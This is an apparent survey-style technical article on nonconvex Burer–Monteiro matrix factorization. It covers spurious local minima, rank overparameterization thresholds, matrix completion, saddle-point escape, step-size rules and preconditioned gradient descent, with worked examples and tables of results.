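$$\ell(X) = \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(X_{11}+X_{22}-1)^2 + \tfrac12(X_{11}-X_{22}-1)^2 + 2\kappa X_{12}^2,$$

which measures the trace, the difference of the diagonal entries and the off-diagonal entry. The condition number is $\kappa$. Use one column, $R = (x,y)^\top$, which is all that $X^*$ requires. At $x = 0$ and $y^2 = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$ the gradient is zero, and a small nonzero $x$ changes the objective, to second order, by

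$$\frac{2\kappa(\kappa-3)}{\kappa+1}\,x^2.$$

For $\kappa > 3$ this is positive and the point is a spurious local minimum. With $\kappa = 5$, a descent method on the factored problem can stall at $\operatorname{diag}(0,\tfrac23)$, where the objective is $5/3$ instead of zero. The trace there is not far from its correct value, but the factor has to turn through a right angle to reach $(1,0)$. During that turn the matrix's off-diagonal entry $xy$ is nonzero, and the loss penalises that entry heavily.

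The example is the smallest case of a family in McRae and Zhang (2026), *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*. Its threshold of 3 matches that of the weighted example of Li and colleagues.

For several years, proofs ruled out spurious second-order stationary points only for $L/\mu < 3/2$, while counterexamples were known at $L/\mu = 3$. Zhang (2022) closed this gap in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*. If $L/\mu < 3$ and $r \ge r^*$, every second-order stationary point is global, and for $L/\mu \ge 3$ some losses have a spurious one at $r = r^*$. The threshold $L/\mu = 3$ corresponds to a restricted isometry constant of $\delta = 1/2$.

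A good starting point can make up for a larger restricted isometry constant $\delta$. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, prove that a descent algorithm recovers $X^*$ exactly if it starts at $R_0$ with $f(R_0) \le (1-\delta)^2 f(0)$ and converges to a second-order stationary point. In the example with $\kappa = 5$, $\delta$ is $2/3$, so the guarantee requires $f(R_0) \le f(0)/9$. The user can compute both values of $f$, but still needs a bound on $\delta$.

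### More columns tolerate a larger condition number

Zhang's main theorem covers every finite condition number. Suppose the minimiser of $\ell$ over positive semidefinite matrices has rank $r^*$. If

$$r > \tfrac14\left(\tfrac L\mu - 1\right)^2 r^*, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac L\mu < 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{r}{r^*}},$$

then every second-order stationary point of the factored problem is global. McRae and Zhang show that the condition is exact. For every $r \ge r^*$ they construct a squared error with $L/\mu = 1+2\sqrt{r/r^*}$ that has a spurious second-order stationary point, and any larger ratio turns it into a local minimum.

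| Condition number $L/\mu$ | Equivalent $\delta$ | Columns needed, $r^* = 1$ | Columns needed, $r^* = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 5 | 21 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 26 | 126 |
| 21 | 0.91 | 101 | 501 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the matrix, except that $n$ columns are always enough.

A weaker form of the theorem has a short proof, which also shows how it relates to the zero-column argument. Let $R$ be a second-order stationary point, $X = RR^\top$ and $S = \nabla\ell(X)$, so that $SR = 0$. Filling a zero column showed earlier that $v^\top Sv \ge 0$ for every $v$. If there is no zero column, take instead the weakest combination of columns, a unit vector $w$ for which $\|Rw\|^2$ equals $\sigma_r(X)$, the smallest of the $r$ leading eigenvalues. Add $t\,vw^\top$ to $R$, with $v$ orthogonal to the columns of $R$. The product changes by $t\big(v(Rw)^\top + (Rw)v^\top\big)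 + t^2vv^\top$, and the absence of negative curvature gives

$$v^\top S v + L\,\sigma_r(X)\,\|v\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The second term is the price of reusing an occupied column, and it disappears when the columns are dependent.

Now let $X_\perp$ be the part of $X^*$ outside the column space of $R$, that is $PX^*P$ with $P$ the projection onto the orthogonal complement. Writing $X_\perp$ as a sum of at most $r^*$ terms $vv^\top$ and adding the inequalities gives $\langle S,X_\perp\rangle \ge -L\sigma_r(X)\operatorname{tr}X_\perp$. Since $SR = 0$, the left side equals $\langle S,X^*-X\rangle$. Strong convexity and the optimality of $X^*$ then yield

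$$\mu\|X-X^*\|_F^2 \le \langle S, X-X^*\rangle \le L\,\sigma_r(X)\operatorname{tr}X_\perp.$$

If the columns of $X$ and $X^*$ are orthogonal, then $\|X-X^*\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2+\|X^*\|_F^2$. This is at least $r\sigma_r(X)^2 + (\operatorname{tr}X^*)^2/r^*$, which is at least $2\sqrt{r/r^*}\,\sigma_r(X)\operatorname{tr}X^*$. McRae and Zhang prove the same bound, with $X_\perp$ in place of $X^*$, when the columns are not orthogonal. So $X = X^*$ whenever $L/\mu < 2\sqrt{r/r^*}$. A more careful choice of test matrices raises this threshold to $1+2\sqrt{r/r^*}$. Extra columns help because a matrix with $r$ sizeable eigenvalues lies far from a target of rank $r^*$. If the matrix does not have $r$ sizeable eigenvalues, one column of its factor is small and can be reused with little increase in the objective.

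Zhang also tested the effect numerically on a loss with $n = 5$, $r^* = 2$ and a spurious point at $r = 3$. When started close to that point, accelerated gradient descent failed in about 95 of 100 runs. With a fourth column it succeeded in all 100.

The assumption here is easier to check than restricted isometry, since for a squared error $L$ and $\mu$ are the extreme eigenvalues of a known matrix. But with fewer measurements than distinct entries, $\mu$ is zero. Zhang suggests adding $\tfrac c2\|X\|_F^2$ to the loss, which makes $\mu$ at least $c$. If the original loss has $L = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, then $c = 0.1$ gives a condition number of 11, and the guarantee then requires more than $25r^*$ columns. The extra term also moves the minimiser, and the new one may not have low rank, so $r^*$ in the formula becomes another unknown.

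### More columns can also create a trap

With few measurements, $\mu$ can be positive only if the rank is restricted, as in restricted isometry. McRae and Zhang show that the threshold above still holds if $L$ and $\mu$ bound the curvature only on matrices of rank at most $r+r^*$. Adding columns then raises the permitted condition number, but it also enlarges the set of matrices on which the loss must be well conditioned.

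One of their constructions, with numbers filled in, shows the second effect winning. Let $X^*$ be the $5\times5$ matrix $\operatorname{diag}(1,0,0,0,0)$, let $E = X - X^*$ and take the loss

$$\|E\|_F^2 - \tfrac{5}{48}\left(2E_{11}-E_{22}-E_{33}-E_{44}-E_{55}\right)^2.$$

This loss is relatively flat in only one direction, a matrix of rank 5. Low-rank matrices cannot align closely with that direction, so the restricted condition number starts small and grows with the rank.

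| Columns $r$ | Restricted condition number at rank $r+1$ | Permitted, $1+2\sqrt r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |

With one, two or three columns, the factored problem has no spurious local minimum. With four, it has one at $\tfrac5{14}\operatorname{diag}(0,1,1,1,1)$, where the loss is $2/7$. Adding a fifth column removes this local minimum, because the new column is zero at that point and making it nonzero can lower the loss.

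The effect also occurs outside special constructions. McRae and Zhang ran a second-order method on $50\times51$ matrices of rank 2 with 475 Gaussian measurements, averaging over 50 random draws. Runs with $r = 2$ recovered the matrix, runs with slightly more columns sometimes stopped at spurious minima, and runs with many more columns succeeded again. Adding a column or two as a precaution may therefore make recovery less likely when measurements are scarce.

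### Noise and the nuclear norm penalty

Real measurements contain errors, so the data are $\mathcal A(X^*) + \xi$ for some noise vector $\xi$. The usual remedy is to minimise $\ell(X) = \tfrac12\|\mathcal A(X-X^*)-\xi\|^2$ plus a nuclear norm penalty. As before, the factored form may have spurious minima. In addition, the solution of the convex problem is no longer $X^*$ and might have a high rank.

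McRae (2024), in *Low solution rank of the matrix LASSO under RIP*, answers both. Let $\eta$ be the largest singular value of the noise matrix $\sum_i\xi_iA_i/\sqrt k$. Suppose restricted isometry holds at rank $2r^*$ with constant $\delta^*$, and

$$\delta^* + \frac{\eta}{\lambda} \le \frac1{16}.$$

Then the convex problem has a unique solution, and its rank is at most $1.1\,r^*$. For $r^* \le 9$, the rank is therefore at most $r^*$, so the factored problem needs no spare column. If $r$ is at least the rank of that solution and restricted isometry holds at rank $2r$ with $\delta < 1/3$, every second-order stationary point of the factored problem gives the convex solution.

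A user can meet the condition on $\lambda$ by estimating the noise level, simulating $\eta$ from the known $A_i$, and setting $\lambda$ accordingly. With $\delta^* = 1/32$, $\lambda$ must be at least $32\eta$. The condition on $\delta^*$ has the same drawback as before, and it also requires nearly perfect measurements. A large $\lambda$ makes the estimate less accurate, because the penalty shrinks the singular values and produces an error of order $\sqrt{r^*}\lambda$.

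Later work relaxed these constants. Ouyang, Pong and Yue proved in 2025 that the condition $\delta < 1/(1+\sqrt{r^*/r})$ at rank $r+r^*$ is enough for the penalised problem if the convex problem has a solution of rank $r^*$. This is the threshold of Zhang's theorem in another form, and for $r = r^*$ it equals $1/2$. Under the same isometry condition, but without assuming a low-rank convex solution, McRae and Zhang bound the distance from any second-order stationary point to $X^*$:

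$$\|UV^\top - X^*\|_F \le \frac{6\sqrt{r^*}\,\lambda + \sqrt{r+r^*}\,\max(\eta-\lambda,0)}{1/(1+\sqrt{r^*/r}) - \delta}.$$

If $\lambda \ge \eta$, the second term is zero and the numerator no longer depends on $r$. With no penalty, the error can grow like $\sqrt r$, because each extra column lets the factors fit more noise.

The bound covers rectangular factors, which cause another difficulty when $\lambda = 0$. The product $UV^\top$ stays the same if one factor doubles and the other halves, so the factors can become very unequal in size. Earlier analyses, such as *Non-square matrix sensing without spurious local minima via the Burer-Monteiro approach* (2016), added a term that penalises the difference between $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$. McRae and Zhang's proof does not use this term.

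Guaranteeing recovery by factoring still requires a smaller $\delta$, and so generally more measurements, than convex methods do. Convex methods recover the matrix whenever $\delta < 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ at rank $2r^*$, whereas the factored problem with $r = r^*$ can have a spurious local minimum from $\delta = 1/2$ upwards. The usual response is to add columns, which works if $\delta$ does not grow much with the rank.

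### Matrix completion and rank-one measurements

Restricted isometry fails in matrix completion. If the entry in row 1 and column 2 is missing, the matrix with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, but its measurements are all zero. *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (2018) notes that the property holds only approximately, and only for matrices that are both low-rank and sufficiently dense.

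Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, therefore assume that the true matrix $X^* = ZZ^\top$ is spread out, meaning that no row of $Z$ is much longer than the average row, a condition called incoherence. They also assume that the singular values of $Z$ are of similar size and that each entry is observed independently with probability $p$. To keep the search among spread-out matrices, they add a penalty on rows of $R$ that are too long. If $p$ is at least $1/n$ times a polynomial in $r$, $\log n$ and the constants in these assumptions, then with high probability every local minimum recovers $X^*$.

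Their proof for rank 1 again looks for negative curvature along the true factor. Suppose first that all entries are visible and $z$ has length one, so the objective is $\tfrac12\|xx^\top - zz^\top\|_F^2$. At a second-order stationary point $x$:

- The inner product of the gradient with $x$ is zero, which gives $\langle x,z\rangle^2 = \|x\|^4$.
- The curvature along $z$ is non-negative, which gives $\|x\|^2 + 2\langle x,z\rangle^2 \ge 1$ and so $\|x\|^2 \ge \tfrac13$.
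- The inner product of the gradient with $z$ is zero, which gives $\langle x,z\rangle(1-\|x\|^2) = 0$. Since $\langle x,z\rangle^2 \ge \tfrac19$, $x$ has length one, and the first equation makes it $z$ or $-z$.

Every quantity in these steps is a sum over the entries of the matrix. A random sample of the entries estimates such sums accurately when no single entry dominates, so each step still holds, up to a small error. A proof that starts by showing that the stationary points are eigenvectors would not carry over, because they need not be eigenvectors when only some entries are observed.

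Users can check almost none of these assumptions. Incoherence is a property of the unknown matrix, and the sampling assumption is doubtful in the standard application, predicting film ratings, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch. The assumptions also matter. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) reports completion problems with exponentially many spurious solutions, on which gradient methods fail.

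Measurements of the form $A_i = a_ib_i^\top$, with random vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, take less memory to store than dense Gaussian matrices, but they also violate restricted isometry. With $k$ measurements of an $m\times n$ matrix and vector entries of typical size 1, measuring $A_i$ itself gives $\|\mathcal A(A_i)\|^2$ of at least about $mn/k$ times $\|A_i\|_F^2$. For a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix and 10,000 measurements, this factor is 100.

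*Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (McRae, 2026) avoids this by weakening the upper bound. The measurements must still not shrink the error $X - X^*$ too much for any $X$ of rank at most $r$, but the upper bound on measured length has to hold only for matrices of the form $BX^* + X^*C$. These matrices depend on $X^*$ and not on the $A_i$, so they usually do not include the troublesome $A_i$. If the ratio of the upper constant to the lower one is below about 1.42, every second-order stationary point lies close to $X^*$, and coincides with it when there is no noise. Random rank-one measurements satisfy the conditions with high probability once $k$ is of order $r(m+n)\log(m+n)$, which for $r$ near $r^*$ is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum number needed.

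The result still does not cover matrix completion. Without a row penalty, a second-order stationary point could be concentrated on unobserved entries, and the lower bound on measured length fails for such a matrix. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) also calls these guarantees' requirements on the amount and uniformity of data quite stringent.

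## Getting an algorithm to a local minimum

The guarantees so far apply to local minima and second-order stationary points, but an algorithm usually stops wherever the gradient is small. In the worked example with $Y = \operatorname{diag}(5,3,1)$, three of the four products with zero gradient are not solutions, so a solver has to avoid stopping at them.

Smooth problems are easier. With symmetric factors or the nuclear norm penalty, a second-order stationary point with linearly dependent columns is already a global minimum, so the algorithm need not find a local minimum first. With sparse or non-negative factors it must, and the results on saddle points below do not cover these cases because they assume a smooth objective.

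### Why gradient descent seldom ends at a saddle point

Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ replaces $R$ by $R - \alpha\nabla f(R)$. Near a stationary point, each step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$ by about $1-\alpha h$. The displacement shrinks if $h$ is positive and grows if $h$ is negative.

The scalar objective $\tfrac12(uv-2)^2+\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ has a saddle at the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalue $-1$ along $u=v$ and $3$ along $u=-v$. Near the origin, each step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha=0.1$ multiplies the component along $u=v$ by about 1.1 and the component along $u=-v$ by about 0.7. A run that starts near the origin, a millionth of a unit off the line $u=-v$, therefore takes about 145 steps to get one unit away from that line.

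A saddle point with a negative Hessian eigenvalue is called a strict saddle. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) recounts a 2016 proof that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point if the saddles are isolated and the step size $\alpha$ is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of the objective. Later work extended the result to other algorithms. The starting points that lead to a given strict saddle either lie on a surface of lower dimension, or the algorithm later maps them onto it. If the step size is small enough, each iteration is a smoothly invertible map, so these points have measure zero.

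The theorem does not limit how long the escape takes. *A Newton-Based Method for Nonconvex Optimization with Fast Evasion of Saddle Points* (2017) includes a test on 943 users' ratings of 1,682 films, using factors with two columns. Gradient descent stalled at a point where the Hessian still had an eigenvalue of about $-12.16$. Something similar happens in a small network (see "Two-layer neural networks with weight decay"). Fast convergence from a random start has been proved for some specific problems, but according to *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), matrix completion was not yet among them.

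The argument also has a gap, because the theorem excludes convergence to a particular saddle, but the iterates could approach a set of saddles without settling on any of them. Such sets exist in factored problems because rotation turns most saddles into continuous families. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) closes this gap for scalar and rank-one factorisations.

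### Adding noise or using curvature

Perturbed gradient descent has a bound on its running time. Whenever the gradient is small, the algorithm moves to a random point in a small ball around the current one, then continues as usual. Suppose it is near a strict saddle with eigenvalue $-\gamma$, and compare two runs whose starting points differ slightly along the corresponding eigenvector. After $t$ steps their difference has grown by a factor of roughly $(1+\alpha\gamma)^t$, so they cannot both stay near the saddle. The starting points from which the algorithm fails to escape therefore form a very thin slice of the ball, and a random point is unlikely to land in it.

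The time bound follows from how much the objective falls per step. A step at a point with gradient norm above $\varepsilon$ lowers the objective by about $\varepsilon^2$. An escape takes about $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ steps and lowers it by about $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, which is again $\varepsilon^2$ per step. Since the objective cannot fall below its minimum, the algorithm finishes in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. It ends at a point with gradient norm at most $\varepsilon$ and no Hessian eigenvalue below about $-\sqrt\varepsilon$. The bound assumes that neither the gradient nor the Hessian changes too fast.

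*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) applies the method to $\tfrac12\|RR^\top - X^*\|_F^2$ with exactly $r^*$ columns. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest nonzero singular value of $X^*$. At every $R$, the gradient norm is at least $\sigma^{3/2}/24$, or the Hessian has an eigenvalue of at most $-\sigma/3$, or $R$ is within $\sqrt\sigma/3$ of a global minimum. Once the algorithm reaches a point where the first two conditions fail, it must be close to a global minimum, even if it started exactly at a saddle.

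Li, Zhu and Tang (2017) prove in *Geometry of Factored Nuclear Norm Regularization* that every stationary point of the factored nuclear norm problem is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, provided that the loss has a condition number of at most 1.5 on matrices of rank up to $4r$. With exactly $r^*$ columns, the Hessian at every saddle has an eigenvalue of at most $-0.099\,\mu\,\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss and $\sigma$ is here the smallest nonzero singular value of the convex solution. With more than $r^*$ columns, the bound is $-0.12\,\mu\min(\tfrac12\rho^2,\sigma)$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the stacked factors at the saddle. A saddle with one very short column may therefore have only weak negative curvature, and an algorithm may need many more steps to leave it.

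At each step, a trust-region method builds a quadratic model of the objective from the gradient and the Hessian, and moves to the model's lowest point within a given radius. At a strict saddle, this lowest point lies on the boundary in a direction of negative curvature, so the method moves even though the gradient is zero. If the objective falls by much less than the model predicted, the method shrinks the radius and tries again.

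### The objective grows with the fourth power

Most of these results assume a globally Lipschitz gradient, that is, a finite bound $L$ on the curvature everywhere. Factored objectives violate this assumption. For example, a squared error that is quadratic in $X$ is a polynomial of degree four in $R$, so its curvature grows like $\|R\|_F^2$.

Fitting the number 1 by $u^2$ gives the objective $f(u) = \tfrac12(u^2-1)^2$. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha = 0.1$ maps $u$ to $u(1.2-0.2u^2)$. From $u = 3$ the iterates are $-1.8$, then $-0.99$, and they converge to $-1$. From $u = 4$ they are $-8$, then $92.8$, and they diverge. With a smaller fixed step, gradient descent converges from a wider range of starting points but still diverges from those far enough out.

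The usual fix is to bound the region that contains the iterates. If the objective never increases, the iterates stay in the set of points whose value is no higher than the starting value. If that set is also bounded, the curvature has a finite maximum on it. For $\tfrac12\|RR^\top-X^*\|_F^2$, *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* gives the curvature bound $L = 8\Gamma$ wherever the largest singular value of $R$ is below $\sqrt\Gamma$. The drawback is that the highest curvature in the region then sets the step size for the whole run.

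A line search avoids this by choosing each step separately. The simplest kind, backtracking, starts with a long step and shortens it until the objective falls enough. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* proves that, with a modified backtracking rule, almost no starting point leads to a strict saddle, even without a Lipschitz gradient. For a quadratic loss, an algorithm can compute the best step exactly, because the objective along any line is a quartic polynomial in the step length.

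Bidanets and Stonyakin (2026), in *First-Order Optimization Methods with Generalized Smoothness for Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, replaced the constant $L$ with a bound that depends on the gradient:

$$\|\nabla^2 f(R)\| \le L_0 + L_{2/3}\,\|\nabla f(R)\|_F^{2/3}.$$

The exponent comes from comparing powers. Far from the origin the curvature grows like $\|R\|_F^2$ and the gradient like $\|R\|_F^3$, so the curvature grows like the gradient to the power $2/3$. The loss must be quadratic, with curvature between $\mu > 0$ and $L$ on symmetric matrices. If $b$ is the Frobenius norm of its gradient at zero, then

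$$L_{2/3} = 6L\left(\frac r\mu\right)^{2/3}, \qquad L_0 = \frac{12Lrb}{\mu} + 2b.$$

With $a = \|\nabla f(R)\|_F$, the step size is the average of $1/(L_0+L_{2/3}s^{2/3})$ over $s$ from $a$ to $2a$. In the scalar example, $L_0 = 14$ and $L_{2/3} = 6$. At $u = 4$ the gradient is 120 and the step size is about 0.005, so one step moves $u$ to 3.40 instead of $-8$. Near the solution, the step size rises towards $1/14$.

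With this rule and backtracking, the number of steps to bring the gradient norm down to $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times the gap between the initial value and the minimum, multiplied by $L_0/\varepsilon^2 + L_{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$. For small $\varepsilon$ the first term dominates, as it does for ordinary gradient descent, so the improvement comes in the early phase, when gradients are large.

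Bidanets and Stonyakin tested the step rule on symmetric non-negative factorisation, which groups similar documents or images, using 20 columns. Their variant with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate by its recent gradients, uses the plain gradient instead when Adam's direction is too far from it. They compared against Dyn-NoLips, a 2021 method that measures distances between factors with a fourth-power function.

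| Method | TDT2 news: steps, time | Reuters news: steps, time | CBCL faces: steps, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic step rule | 1,014, 19.2 s | 1,196, 20.2 s | 15,000 (limit), 5.8 s |
| With backtracking | 206, 6.6 s | 243, 4.4 s | 15,000 (limit), 42.0 s |
| With Adam directions | 525, 20.6 s | 521, 17.9 s | 6,764, 5.5 s |
| Dyn-NoLips | 210, 6.5 s | 213, 5.6 s | 9,115, 6.0 s |

The new methods perform about as well as the older Dyn-NoLips, and which variant is best depends on the data. Their practical advantage is that a user can estimate the constants during the run, whereas Dyn-NoLips needs them in advance.

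The result falls short of what the zero-column theorem needs in two ways. It guarantees only a small gradient, and the algorithm stops at once if it starts at the zero factor, where the gradient is exactly zero. It also requires $\mu > 0$ on all symmetric matrices, which excludes matrix completion and any recovery problem with fewer measurements than distinct entries. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proofs that gradient-based methods reach second-order stationary points under conditions of this general kind, so the first problem may be fixable.

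### Keeping the constraints

Burer and Monteiro handled the constraints of a semidefinite program with an augmented Lagrangian. The algorithm minimises

$$\langle C,RR^\top\rangle - \sum_i y_i\,e_i + \frac\beta2\sum_i e_i^2, \qquad e_i = \langle A_i,RR^\top\rangle - b_i,$$

over $R$ without constraints, then replaces each $y_i$ by $y_i - \beta e_i$ and repeats, raising $\beta$ if the violations $e_i$ fall too slowly. This works for any linear constraints, but it satisfies them only in the limit, and each inner problem is again a polynomial of degree four.

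When the constraints are simple, an algorithm can satisfy them at every step. In the Max-Cut program the rows of $R$ have length one, so the feasible set is a product of spheres, which is a smooth curved surface, or manifold. Riemannian gradient descent removes the part of each row's gradient that would change the row's length, takes a step, and rescales the rows to length one. The product of spheres is bounded, so the curvature is also bounded, which avoids the step-size problem.

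An even simpler method updates one row at a time. If $R_i$ is the $i$-th row and $g_i = \sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}R_j$, the objective depends on $R_i$ only through $2\langle R_i,g_i\rangle$, so the best choice is $R_i = -g_i/\|g_i\|$. This update has no step size to choose, and it never increases the objective, which falls by $2(\|g_i\|+\langle R_i,g_i\rangle) \ge 0$. The method can still stop at a spurious local minimum. In the four-node example of O'Carroll and colleagues, every row at the spurious minimum already equals $-g_i/\|g_i\|$, so the update leaves it unchanged.

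*On the Convergence of Block-Coordinate Maximization for Burer-Monteiro Method* (Erdogdu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2018) proves the first convergence rates for this method. After $K$ updates of randomly chosen rows, the smallest expected squared gradient norm so far is at most of order $1/K$. If the objective curves in every direction except rotations, the error near a local optimum shrinks by a constant factor per update. The proof assumes that the method approaches local optima and does not show that it avoids saddles.

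For a dense cost matrix, a row update takes about $2nr$ operations and a Riemannian gradient step takes about $n^2r$. A sweep over all $n$ rows takes about $2n^2r$, so row updates save less work than the per-step counts suggest. Riemannian trust-region steps take more computation because they also need curvature information, but the method has a global convergence guarantee and converges very fast near a solution. Erdogdu and colleagues reported in 2018 that methods that stay on the manifold were usually faster than augmented Lagrangian methods. As of 2023, users had mostly chosen trust-region methods for applications where a proof of optimality matters, such as robot navigation.

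### Spare columns slow gradient descent

Choosing $r > r^*$ gives a solver the dependent columns used to prove optimality and can remove spurious minima, but it can also make gradient descent extremely slow. The simplest example is fitting the number zero with $f(u) = u^4/4$, where the solution has rank 0, so even a single column is one more than it needs.

The gradient is $u^3$, so a gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ gives $u - \alpha u^3$. For small $u$ this increases $1/u^2$ by about $2\alpha$, so after $t$ steps $u$ is about $1/\sqrt{2\alpha t}$. If the algorithm divides the gradient by $u^2$, the step gives $(1-\alpha)u$, and $u$ shrinks geometrically. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a start at $u = 1$, the numbers of steps are as follows.

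| Target for $u$ | Gradient descent | Gradient divided by $u^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 490 | 22 |
| 0.01 | about 50,000 | 44 |
| 0.001 | about 5,000,000 | 66 |

The same happens in matrices. Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang (2023), in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization with Global Optimality Certification*, explain it with the bound

$$f(R_+) - f^* \le \left[1-\alpha c\,\lambda_{\min}(R^\top R)\right]\left(f(R)-f^*\right),$$

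where $R_+$ is the next iterate, $f^*$ the minimum and $c > 0$ a constant. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(R^\top R)$ is the squared length of the shortest combination of columns with unit weights. With $r = r^*$ it stays away from zero near the solution, and the error shrinks geometrically. With spare columns it tends to zero, and so does the progress per step.

A penalty can prevent the slowdown. Each step of gradient descent on $u^4/4 + \lambda u^2/2$ multiplies a small $u$ by about $1-\alpha\lambda$. In the worked example with singular values 5, 3 and 1 and $\lambda = 2$, each step multiplies the size of the spare third column by at most about $1-\alpha$. At $\lambda = 1$, which equals the third singular value, the linear terms cancel and the column shrinks as slowly as in $u^4/4$. The slowdown is worst in noiseless recovery without a penalty, where the gradient of the loss vanishes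 at the solution.

### Preconditioned gradient descent

Zhang and colleagues extend the division by $u^2$ to matrices. Each step of their method consists of three computations:

1. Compute the gradient $D = \nabla f(R)$ and the $r\times r$ matrix $P = R^\top R$.
2. Set $\eta = \|D P^{-1/2}\|_F$.
3. Replace $R$ by $R - \alpha D(P+\eta I)^{-1}$.

The extra work per step is of order $nr^2 + r^3$, which is small when $r$ is much smaller than $n$. In the scalar example $\eta = u^2$, so each step multiplies $u$ by $1-\alpha/2$ and convergence is still geometric.

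The term $\eta I$ keeps short columns from taking huge steps. Suppose a column has length 0.001 and the gradient of the loss scales it by 0.1, so that the corresponding column of $D$ has length 0.0002. Dividing by the squared length of the column, $10^{-6}$, gives a step of $200\alpha$, but adding $\eta = 0.1$ to the divisor reduces the step to about $0.002\alpha$. An earlier method, ScaledGD, uses $\eta = 0$ and behaves erratically with spare columns. If $\eta$ is too large, the method becomes as slow as gradient descent. $\eta$ therefore has to shrink in proportion to the error $\|RR^\top-X^*\|_F$. The error is unknown, but near the solution the formula in step 2 gives a value between $\mu/\sqrt2$ and $2L$ times the error.

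The convergence theorem assumes that the loss has curvature at most $L$, and at least $\mu$ on matrices of rank up to $2r$, and that its unconstrained minimiser is positive semidefinite with rank $r^* \le r$. From a start close enough to the solution,

$$f(R_+) - f^* \le (1-\alpha\tau)\left(f(R)-f^*\right),$$

where $\tau$ depends on $L$, $\mu$ and $r-r^*$ but not on the eigenvalues of the solution. Plain gradient descent with $r = r^*$ needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa L/\mu$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $X^*$. The bound for the preconditioned method has no $\kappa$, but it grows like $(L/\mu)^4$. In the experiments the two methods depended on $L/\mu$ in the same way, so the fourth power probably reflects the proof.

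The main experiments recovered a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 2 from $3nr$ Gaussian measurements, starting near the solution. With two columns and equal eigenvalues, gradient descent and the preconditioned method both converged geometrically. With four columns, gradient descent slowed sharply, while the preconditioned method reached machine precision within a few hundred steps. When one eigenvalue was five times the other, gradient descent stalled even with two columns. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in phase retrieval, which violates their assumptions. They report only one example from a random start, a $4\times4$ problem in which the preconditioned method converged geometrically and ScaledGD diverged.

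From an arbitrary starting point, the algorithm adds noise, as in perturbed gradient descent, and holds $\eta$ fixed. This version reaches an approximate second-order stationary point in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, provided the iterates stay in a bounded region. If the landscape is benign, that point is near a solution, and the algorithm can switch to the shrinking $\eta$.

### When a column is almost zero

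A solver never returns an exactly zero column or an exactly zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues give a version of the rank-deficiency guarantee with explicit errors. Let $f(R) = \ell(RR^\top)$ with $\ell$ convex and twice differentiable. Suppose the gradient of $f$ has norm at most $\varepsilon_g$, its Hessian has no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon_H$, and $\lambda_{\min}(R^\top R) \le \varepsilon_\lambda$. Then

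$$f(R) - f^* \le \tfrac12\|R\|_F\,\varepsilon_g + \operatorname{tr}(X^*)\left(\tfrac12\varepsilon_H + 2L\,\varepsilon_\lambda\right),$$

where $X^*$ is a solution and $L$ is the largest curvature of $\ell$ at $RR^\top$.

The proof follows the earlier one for dependent columns but keeps track of the errors. Let $S = \nabla\ell(RR^\top)$. Convexity gives $f(R)-f^* \le \langle S,RR^\top\rangle - \langle S,X^*\rangle$. When the conditions hold exactly, the first term is zero and $S$ has no negative eigenvalue. When they hold only approximately, the first term is at most $\tfrac12\|R\|_F\,\varepsilon_g$, and every eigenvalue of $S$ is at least $-(\tfrac12\varepsilon_H + 2L\varepsilon_\lambda)$. The $\varepsilon_\lambda$ term appears because the shortest combination of columns with unit-norm coefficients is not exactly zero.

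For example, if $L = 1$, $\operatorname{tr}(X^*) = 2$, $\|R\|_F = \sqrt2$, $\varepsilon_g = \varepsilon_H = 10^{-4}$, and the shortest combination of columns has length 0.01, then $\varepsilon_\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and the value is within about 0.0006 of the minimum.

The bound holds without assumptions about the landscape or how the algorithm found $R$. A user can compute $\varepsilon_g$ and $\varepsilon_\lambda$ directly and estimate $\varepsilon_H$ by power iteration, approximating Hessian-vector products with differences of gradients. The trace of $X^*$ is generally unknown, but a constraint may fix it. If the objective is a non-negative loss plus $\lambda\operatorname{tr}(X)$, the trace is at most $f(R)/\lambda$.

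The bound can be loose because the gradient norm typically shrinks only like the square root of the error in the objective. In the experiments, certifying a given number of digits therefore required a point accurate to about twice as many digits. If the shortest combination of columns is not small, the bound is not very informative, and the user needs one of the tests in "Checking a candidate and adding a column".

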